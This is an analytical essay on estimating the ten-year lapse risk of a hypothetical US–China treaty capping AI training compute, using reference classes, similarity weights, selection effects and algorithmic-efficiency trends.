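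The scores from the table give New START a weight of 6 and the Biological Weapons Convention and the Montreal Protocol a weight of 5 each. The first two declined within ten years, so the estimated chance of decline is (6 + 5)/16, or 69%. Counting the political features double raises the estimate to 75%, and counting the economic features double lowers it to 60%. These figures only illustrate the formula, because the rate at which treaties in general decline can't be estimated from three treaties chosen for their differences.

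#### Learning the weights from past cases

Gilboa and colleagues would prefer not to rely on anyone's opinion about similarity. They describe each case by numbers, such as its score for rivalry or its number of parties, and calculate the distance between two cases *x* and *x*′ as

*d* = √(*w*₁(*x*₁ − *x*₁′)² + *w*₂(*x*₂ − *x*₂′)² + …).

Each *w* sets how much a feature matters. The similarity weight is *e*^(−*d*), so an identical case gets a weight of 1, a case at distance 1 gets 0.37 and one at distance 2 gets 0.14.

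A computer finds the values of *w* by trying many combinations. For each combination, it predicts every past case from all the others and adds up the squares of the errors. It then keeps the combination with the smallest total. If treaties between close rivals had usually turned out the same way, for example, the method would tend to give rivalry a large *w*.

Choosing the weights by computer would be hard to do well for treaties. The arms-control, environmental and technology sets together contain 38 agreements with a known ten-year result, and only eight of them lapsed. With six features to weight, a computer could easily find a combination that fits those eight lapses by coincidence and predicts the next one badly.

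The formula's justification also assumes that a person's estimate from two sets of cases together is always a weighted average of the estimates from each set alone. *Probabilities as Similarity-Weighted Frequencies* (Billot, Gilboa and colleagues, 2005) shows that the formula follows from this assumption. The assumption sounds reasonable. If the estimated risk is 20% from one doctor's records and 30% from another's, the estimate from the combined records should be somewhere in between.

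But the assumption can fail when there is a trend. Gilboa and colleagues imagine that an outcome occurs in 10% of cases with a score of 1, 20% with a score of 2, 30% with a score of 3 and 40% with a score of 4. For a new case with a score of 5, most people would guess 50%. The formula can't give more than 40%, because it only averages past outcomes. This is a serious weakness when forecasting an AI treaty, because AI is changing faster than the technologies covered by most earlier treaties. If faster change makes treaties fail sooner, a forecast based on a weighted average of older treaties' outcomes will be too optimistic.

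The formula also assumes that past cases don't influence one another or the new case. Gilboa and colleagues think this is reasonable for operations on different patients but not for wars, because governments learn from past wars and one war can help cause the next. The researchers know of no method for calculating an objective probability of war. Treaties seem more like wars in this respect, since the American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty led Russia to renounce START II. A similarity-weighted estimate for an AI treaty is therefore better understood as a summary of someone's judgement than as an objective probability.

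### Shared wording

A computer can also measure similarity directly from treaty texts. *Mapping the Universe of International Investment Agreements* (Alschner and Skougarevskiy, 2016) analysed more than 2,100 agreements containing 24,000 articles, far more than a team of lawyers could easily compare by hand. Opinio Juris' *Computational Analysis of International Law* (2016) likens the approach to plagiarism-detection software.

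The program splits each text into overlapping pieces of five characters. It then calculates the Jaccard distance, which is the share of distinct pieces that appear in only one of the two texts. As IISD's *Mappinginvestmenttreaties.com* (2016) explains, identical treaties have a distance of 0 and treaties with no pieces in common have a distance of 1.

For example, "withdraw" contains the pieces "withd", "ithdr", "thdra" and "hdraw", while "withdrew" contains "withd", "ithdr", "thdre" and "hdrew". Of the six different pieces, four appear in only one of the words, so the distance is 4/6, or 0.67, even though the words are forms of the same verb. A single distance means little, so the researchers compare many. If one country's treaties with different partners are all very close to one another, it has probably persuaded those partners to accept its standard text. Alschner and Skougarevskiy found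 that richer countries tended to set the wording in this way.

The method would help trace which older treaties an AI draft had borrowed from, but it is much less useful for predicting how long the resulting treaty would last, because similar words can have very different effects. For example, caps of 10²⁴ and 10²⁷ operations differ by one character, but the second allows a training run a thousand times as large.

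Treaties with very different histories can also share important clauses. START I and the ABM Treaty both allowed a party to leave if "extraordinary events" had jeopardized its "supreme interests", and the Non-Proliferation Treaty has a similar clause. START I expired after 15 years, the United States left the ABM Treaty after almost 30, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty is still in force after more than 50. MIRI's draft AI treaty has much the same test for withdrawal. Text analysis would correctly detect this similarity, but it would not show which of the three outcomes to expect.

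### How far the weights move an estimate

Comparing the arms-control, environmental and technology sets can show how much a disagreement about similarity matters. The calculation defines a lapse the same way for each set, counting the exit of a main party as a lapse, and weights all agreements within a set equally.

A forecaster who thinks rivalry is the main danger to an AI treaty might count each arms-control agreement three times, each technology agreement twice and each environmental agreement once. Another who thinks the main danger is companies that want to sell a valuable product might count each environmental agreement three times, each technology agreement twice and each arms-control agreement once. Both views are defensible for a treaty that would restrict private companies in two rival countries.

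| Set | Lapsed within ten years | Weight if rivalry matters most | Weight if commerce matters most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arms control | 5 of 19 (26%) | 3 | 1 |
| Technology | 2 of 11 (18%) | 2 | 2 |
| Environment | 1 of 8 (13%) | 1 | 3 |
| Weighted ten-year lapse rate | | 20/87 = 23% | 12/65 = 18% |

No source publishes these weights or the resulting rates. Although the two forecasters disagree strongly about which agreements are relevant, their estimates differ by less than five percentage points. Giving every agreement the same weight produces 8 of 38, or 21%, which lies between their estimates. Any weighted average of the three sets must fall between 13% and 26%, the lowest and highest rates among them.

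Decisions about what to count have a larger effect. If one forecaster does not count the American exits from the Paris Agreement as a lapse, because the other members remained bound, the commerce weighting gives 14%. If the other leaves the four near-universal bans out of the arms-control set, because they bind few of the states that most value the weapons, the rivalry weighting gives 27%. The gap between the forecasters could grow from about five points to 13 without either of them changing a weight.

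The small number of agreements adds more uncertainty. Even if all 38 were independent, a rough 95% interval would run from 9% to 37% under the rivalry weighting and from 5% to 32% under the commerce weighting. The intervals overlap so much that the forecasters cannot use the historical record to determine which of them chose better weights.

Weighting individual agreements can change the estimate much more than weighting whole sets. A forecaster who gave almost all the weight to the nuclear deals with North Korea and Iran would get a ten-year lapse rate near 100%, while one who gave it to the near-universal bans would get a rate near zero, and both could offer plausible reasons. Forecasters who already know how the agreements turned out may favour, perhaps without noticing, the ones that support the answer they expect. They can limit this bias by choosing the features and weights before they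 look up the outcomes, or by asking someone who does not know the outcomes to score the agreements.

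## Why a treaty that does not yet exist has no settled reference class

Similarity weights are useful only after a forecaster has decided which past agreements are relevant. The data do not determine which ones are, and philosophers call this difficulty the reference class problem.

The English logician John Venn described the problem in *The Logic of Chance*, first published in 1866. In his example, living in Madeira harms nine in ten English people but helps nine in ten people with tuberculosis. Both statistics can be true, because English people with tuberculosis may be a small part of each group. An Englishman with tuberculosis who is deciding whether to move there therefore can't learn from either statistic what happens to people like himself.

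Hans Reichenbach, a German philosopher of science, advised using "the narrowest class for which reliable statistics can be compiled". For Venn's patient, that would be English people with tuberculosis who had moved to Madeira, provided someone had counted them. Otherwise, the advice gives no way to choose between the two wider groups. An AI treaty has the same problem, because the narrowest class, binding limits on computing power agreed by the United States and China, is empty. The next narrowest include treaties between rival powers and treaties restricting a commercially valuable technology, and neither class contains the other.

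Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that the problem affects people who define probability as a frequency and also those who define it as a degree of belief, if the latter want evidence to constrain what someone may reasonably believe. Hájek answers that probabilities are always relative to some condition. On this view, an AI treaty has one chance of lapsing given that its parties are rivals and another given that it creates an inspectorate, and it has no "true" chance apart from such conditions. A government still has to decide which of these probabilities to act on.

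According to *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, statistical methods can reduce the reference class problem across a large set of predictions but cannot solve it for an individual one. An insurer can check its way of grouping drivers against thousands of claims, but there will never be thousands of AI treaties to check a grouping against.

### One treaty in three classes

If the United States and China signed a binding treaty that capped computing power for AI training and created an international inspectorate, it could be classed with the US–Russian nuclear treaties, with international organizations, or with early agreements on technologies that at least one party already had reason to want. The ten-year rates of lapse or decline were 12.5% for the nuclear treaties, 8.4% for the organizations and 60% for the technology agreements.

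The highest of the three rates is seven times the lowest, but they measure different things. The first counts lapses, the second counts organizations that ceased to exist, including those with successors, and the third counts agreements that lapsed or declined. The table uses the same outcomes for all three reference classes as far as the data allow.

| Class | Lapsed within ten years | Lapsed or declined within ten years |
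|---|---|---|
| US–Russian nuclear treaties | 1 of 8 (12.5%) | 2 of 8 (25%) |
| International organizations | About 7% | Unknown |
| Early agreements on a useful technology | 1 of 5 (20%) | 3 of 5 (60%) |

The 7% estimate for organizations assumes a constant yearly risk of ending without a successor. Counting only lapses narrows the range of estimates to between 7% and 20%, so much of the apparent disagreement came from counting different outcomes rather than from using different reference classes. The highest estimate is still nearly three times the lowest, and the two smaller classes have too few members to show which is right.

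### Only agreements that governments were willing to make

Every lapse rate comes from agreements that governments were willing to conclude, and better similarity scores cannot correct for the missing agreements that were never concluded. The forecaster who weighted five reference classes in 2023 also looked for a good reference class for how often proposed agreements are concluded, and found none.

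*Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) points out that governments can choose treaties that they will find easy to keep. Other scholars had found that states usually comply with treaties even though punishment is rare, and had concluded that enforcement was mostly unnecessary. The paper compares this reasoning to that of a school board member who wants to know whether budget cuts harm orchestras. She attends fifteen concerts in a district that has cut rehearsals by 75% and fifteen in a district that has not, and hears about the same number of mistakes in each. But the orchestras with fewer rehearsals may have switched to easier music.

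Enforcement limits that choice. In a simple model, two countries each charge tariffs of 100%. Both gain if both cut their tariffs, but each gains more if only the other does. A deal lasts only if a country that cheats would lose more from the return to high tariffs than it gained by cheating. The threat of two periods of high tariffs can sustain a 5% cut, but even the threat of a permanent return could not sustain a cut of more than about 37%. Governments that are unwilling to punish cheating will therefore sign only shallow deals, and compliance will look excellent.

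Some nuclear treaties fit this account. The SALT I Interim Agreement froze the number of land-based missile launchers when the United States was building none, and it let the Soviet Union finish those under construction. SALT II would have allowed the number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50% to 70%. The INF Treaty and START I count against the account because they required large cuts. Downs and colleagues accept that some deep agreements have little enforcement, but they doubt that these two were as deep as they appear, because the Soviet system that had built the weapons was collapsing.

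They also point to cheating under the Washington Naval Treaty, which they consider the most ambitious arms-control agreement ever made. The American aircraft carriers *Lexington* and *Saratoga* weighed about 36,000 tons when the limit was 33,000, and a Japanese cruiser was 20% heavier than Japan had announced. They also cite the battleship *Yamato*, but it was not a case of cheating, because Japan began building it in November 1937, after the treaty had expired.

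Enforcement can make a deeper agreement work. Between 1954 and 1978, oil tankers routinely discharged far more oil at sea than international rules allowed. Governments then required tankers to have separate tanks for ballast water and let ports detain ships without the right certificate. A day in detention cost the operator about $20,000, and compliance became almost perfect. *Ethical and Practical Considerations for an Agreement to Ensure Equitable Vaccine Access* cites more recent research by Hoffman and colleagues, who found that treaties outside trade and finance have often missed their goals and that adding enforcement is the most promising change. That research does not cover how long treaties last.

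A made-up example shows how selection could skew a lapse rate. Suppose 10% of shallow treaties and 50% of deep ones lapse within ten years. If nine in ten treaties on record are shallow, the overall rate is 14%. A forecaster who applied that rate to a deep AI treaty would underestimate its risk of lapsing by more than a factor of three.

#### Whether treaties also change behaviour

Critics of this argument accept that governments tend to sign treaties they can keep, but say this doesn't mean treaties have no effect. Much of the debate has been about one rule, Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's (IMF) founding agreement. Governments that accept it promise not to restrict payments for things such as imports. The political scientist Beth Simmons estimated in 2000 that accepting the article made a government up to 27 percentage points less likely to impose restrictions.

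von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, asked whether governments complied because of the commitment or because of the conditions that had led them to make it. Political will, for example, could lead a government both to sign and to comply. A model that allowed for such unmeasured causes cut the estimate to about 13 points.

Simmons and Hopkins (2005) replied in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* that a treaty can both select governments that intend to comply and constrain them afterward. Ratification is politically difficult, so mainly governments that intend to comply will sign. If they later face a temptation they did not foresee, they have a reason to resist it because breaking the treaty would damage their reputation. When Simmons and Hopkins reran von Stein's model without the correction for selection, the estimated effect was 16 points instead of 13,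 so most of the drop from 27 had come from other choices, especially how the model handled time. But the 95% interval around the 13-point estimate included zero, so the data could not rule out that the commitment had no effect in that case.

A later reanalysis, *Flexible Causal Inference for Political Science* (Braumoeller, Marra and colleagues, 2018), supports parts of both arguments. Using a model with less rigid assumptions, it estimated that Article VIII made the governments that accepted it 5.9 percentage points less likely to impose restrictions, an effect that lasted about a decade. For governments that had not accepted it, the effect would have been 10.5 points. The governments that stayed out would have had to change their behaviour more, as Downs and colleagues would expect, but the commitment still seems to have influenced those that joined.

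Currency rules differ greatly from AI rules, and none of these studies measured how long the commitment lasted. They do show that a treaty can restrain governments that already wanted to comply. An AI treaty would also have to be acceptable to its signatories, so selection distorts the forecast only if the treaty would require more than the agreements governments usually accept. A channel for reporting incidents would not require more, but a ban on larger training runs almost certainly would.

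### The circumstances that would produce an AI treaty

President Trump opposes global regulation of AI, so any forecast of how long a binding treaty would last has to assume that something has changed. A frightening accident might have persuaded both governments to act, or one of them might have accepted limits on AI in return for access to chips. Whatever brought the treaty about would also affect its chance of lasting.

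The numbers below are invented. They show how much it matters whether a forecaster takes this into account.

| | A serious AI scare | No scare |
|---|---|---|
| How likely this future looks today | 10% | 90% |
| Chance that it produces a treaty | 60% | 2% |
| Chance that the treaty lapses within ten years | 15% | 50% |

Out of 1,000 such futures, 100 would include a scare, and 60 of those would produce a treaty. The other 900 would produce 18 treaties. Nine treaties would lapse in each group, for a total of 18 out of 78, or 23%. A forecaster who weighted the two lapse rates by how likely each future looks today would get 47%, because that calculation ignores that most treaties would come from the unlikely futures with a scare.

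The scare might instead make a treaty more fragile, if governments accepted strict limits while they were afraid and regretted them later. The Agreed Framework followed a crisis over North Korea's plutonium and collapsed after eight years. But the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the 1963 ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis, and it has lasted. A forecaster can estimate separately how long a treaty would last if it followed a scare or came from a trade bargain, but past lapse rates do not show which kind an AI treaty would be.

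### Whether the old rates still hold

In late 2026, a complete ten-year rate can cover only agreements that began by 2016. Helfer's counts of withdrawals cover 1945 to 2004, so they would not show any change after 2004 in how readily governments leave.

The mine-ban convention's recent losses look like evidence of such a change. In Helfer's data, treaties lose about 1% of their members every five years, so a treaty with 166 parties would lose one or two. The mine-ban convention lost five in under two months. At Helfer's rate, if governments decided independently, a treaty of that size would have only about a 3% chance of losing five or more parties within five years.

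But the five governments were all responding to the same threat from Russia, so their exits are closer to one event than to five. The comparison also uses a treaty that attracts attention because members left it, when a forecaster could have checked hundreds of others.

Withdrawal can also be a bargaining tactic. Helfer describes how the United States left the International Labour Organization and UNESCO in the 1970s and 1980s to press them to change, and later rejoined both. It is too early to know whether the exits of 2025 and 2026 will last.

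Earlier shifts did not always continue. International organizations died at a much higher rate in the 1940s than in the 1980s, so a forecast based on the 1940s rate would have been far too pessimistic. The recent exits justify a somewhat higher, less certain estimate, but they are too few and too closely connected to replace the older rates.

### A limit that weakens every year

Most earlier treaty limits meant much the same at the end of the treaty as at the beginning. New START capped deployed warheads at 1,550, and a warhead was about as destructive when the treaty ended in 2026 as when it began in 2011. The effect of a limit on computing power would change over time because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable AI systems with less computing power.

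*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, with a 95% interval of five to fourteen months. The table shows what different rates would mean over five years. DeepSeek-R1 used about four times the computing limit in MIRI's draft treaty, and the last column shows how soon after R1's release a training run at the limit could match it.

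| Yearly gain in efficiency | After five years, the same computing power does the work of | Time until a run at MIRI's limit could match DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8-fold (halving every 14 months) | 20 times as much | 28 months |
| 2.8-fold (halving every 8 months) | 180 times as much | 16 months |
| 3-fold | 243 times as much | 15 months |
| 5.3-fold (halving every 5 months) | 4,100 times as much | 10 months |
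| 6-fold | 7,800 times as much | 9 months |

These projections do not appear in any published source, and they assume that the yearly gain stays constant. They could be much too high for a treaty that keeps training runs small. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) found that most of the measured gains came from methods that help more as training scales up, and that progress for small models had been far slower. On the other hand, AI systems that can do AI research might speed progress up.

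Governments could lower the limit to compensate, but if efficiency tripled each year, they would have to cut it by two-thirds every year. A cap that began at 10²⁴ operations would have to fall to about 4 × 10²¹ after five years, which is below the level at which MIRI's draft now starts to require approval. Even the members of the Montreal Protocol, who tightened it unusually quickly, did not do so every year.

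*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes to slow the gains by banning research that makes AI training more efficient. Inspectors would rely partly on interviews and whistleblowers to enforce the ban. A new algorithm is much easier to hide than a building full of chips, so how long the limit stays useful could depend on the part of the treaty that is hardest to verify.

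A lapse rate taken from older treaties could therefore be accurate and still mislead someone who wants to know whether AI development would be under control. After five years, the treaty might still be in force, with every party complying, but permit systems it was meant to prevent. The chance that its numerical limit still matters needs a separate estimate, based mainly on the pace of AI research and how easily the parties could change the limit.

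### Whether to start from a reference class at all

Psychologists have found good reasons to distrust forecasts that ignore past rates. *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (Kahneman and Lovallo, 1993) calls this approach the inside view, as opposed to the outside view, which starts from how similar cases turned out. Given the difficulties above, a forecaster might prefer the inside view and think directly about the United States, China and AI.

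Kahneman learned the difference while helping to write a school curriculum. His team expected to finish in about two years. He then asked one member, an expert on curricula, what had happened to other teams that reached the same stage. The expert recalled that about 40% had never finished and that the rest had taken seven to ten years. The expert had known this but had not thought to use it. The team eventually took eight years.

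Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large construction projects, turned the idea into a planning method. He and his colleagues collected data on 258 transport projects and found that railways cost an average of 45% more than forecast. A planner can use such figures to add a realistic margin to the budget for a new line. The method works well for railways because many have been completed, builders face similar problems each time, and everyone measures the overrun in money. Treaties have none of these advantages to the same degree.

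Critics say that for unusual cases the outside view only moves the argument to the choice of reference class. Forecasters call this "reference class tennis", in which each side answers the other's class with one that suits it better. A supporter of an AI treaty could cite the 8.4% of organizations that died within ten years, and an opponent could cite the 60% of agreements on useful technologies that lapsed or declined. Both could honestly say they were taking the outside view. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, argued in 2010 that the outside view is reliable when a new case has much the same causes as the old ones, as when students predict when they will finish an essay. He said it should not be used to end an argument about something new.

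The criticism is fair, but it doesn't show that the inside view would do better. In Green and Armstrong's experiments, experts who relied on their own judgement did barely better than chance. Past rates also help identify extreme forecasts. Someone who is 95% sure that an AI treaty would collapse within five years should be able to explain why it would do so much worse than almost every group of agreements on record. There may be a good explanation, such as the pace of algorithmic progress, but others could challenge it once it was stated.

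### What forecasters can do about it

Choosing the reference class before looking up the outcomes helps keep forecasters from picking one that gives the answer they want, as it does with similarity weights. But anyone likely to forecast an AI treaty already knows how the Iran deal ended, and agreements that governments refused to sign will be missing from any class, however it is chosen.

A forecaster can also report rates for several reference classes to show how much the forecast depends on the choice of class. This works only if every rate measures the same outcome over the same period. Otherwise, readers may draw a false comparison, like the one between 8.4% and 60%.

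The three lapse rates for the imagined treaty average 13%. An average is usually safer than one class chosen by instinct, because errors in opposite directions partly cancel, but it does not correct errors that all point the same way. All three classes leave out agreements that governments were unwilling to make, and none contains a limit that weakens as quickly as one on computing power would. If both omissions make the rates too low, the average is also too low, and adding a fourth class with the same omissions would not help.

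The usual 95% interval for 1 lapse in 8 treaties runs from less than 1% to 53%, and for 1 in 5 it runs from less than 1% to 72%. These intervals account only for the small number of cases. They assume that the AI treaty belongs to the class, so doubt about the class should make them wider. With enough doubt, the interval would run from 0% to 100%, which would accurately reflect the uncertainty but would not help anyone decide whether to sign.

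A government or a company still needs one probability to act on, and it can use one without claiming to know the underlying rate precisely. Two forecasters might both put the chance of a lapse at 20%, one after studying 500 similar treaties and the other after studying five. They should accept the same bets today. But if the parties then published a text with a five-year term and no way to lower the cap, the second forecaster should change the estimate much more than the first. Anyone forecasting an AI treaty also has few similar cases to study, and should be just as ready to change the estimate when the terms are known.
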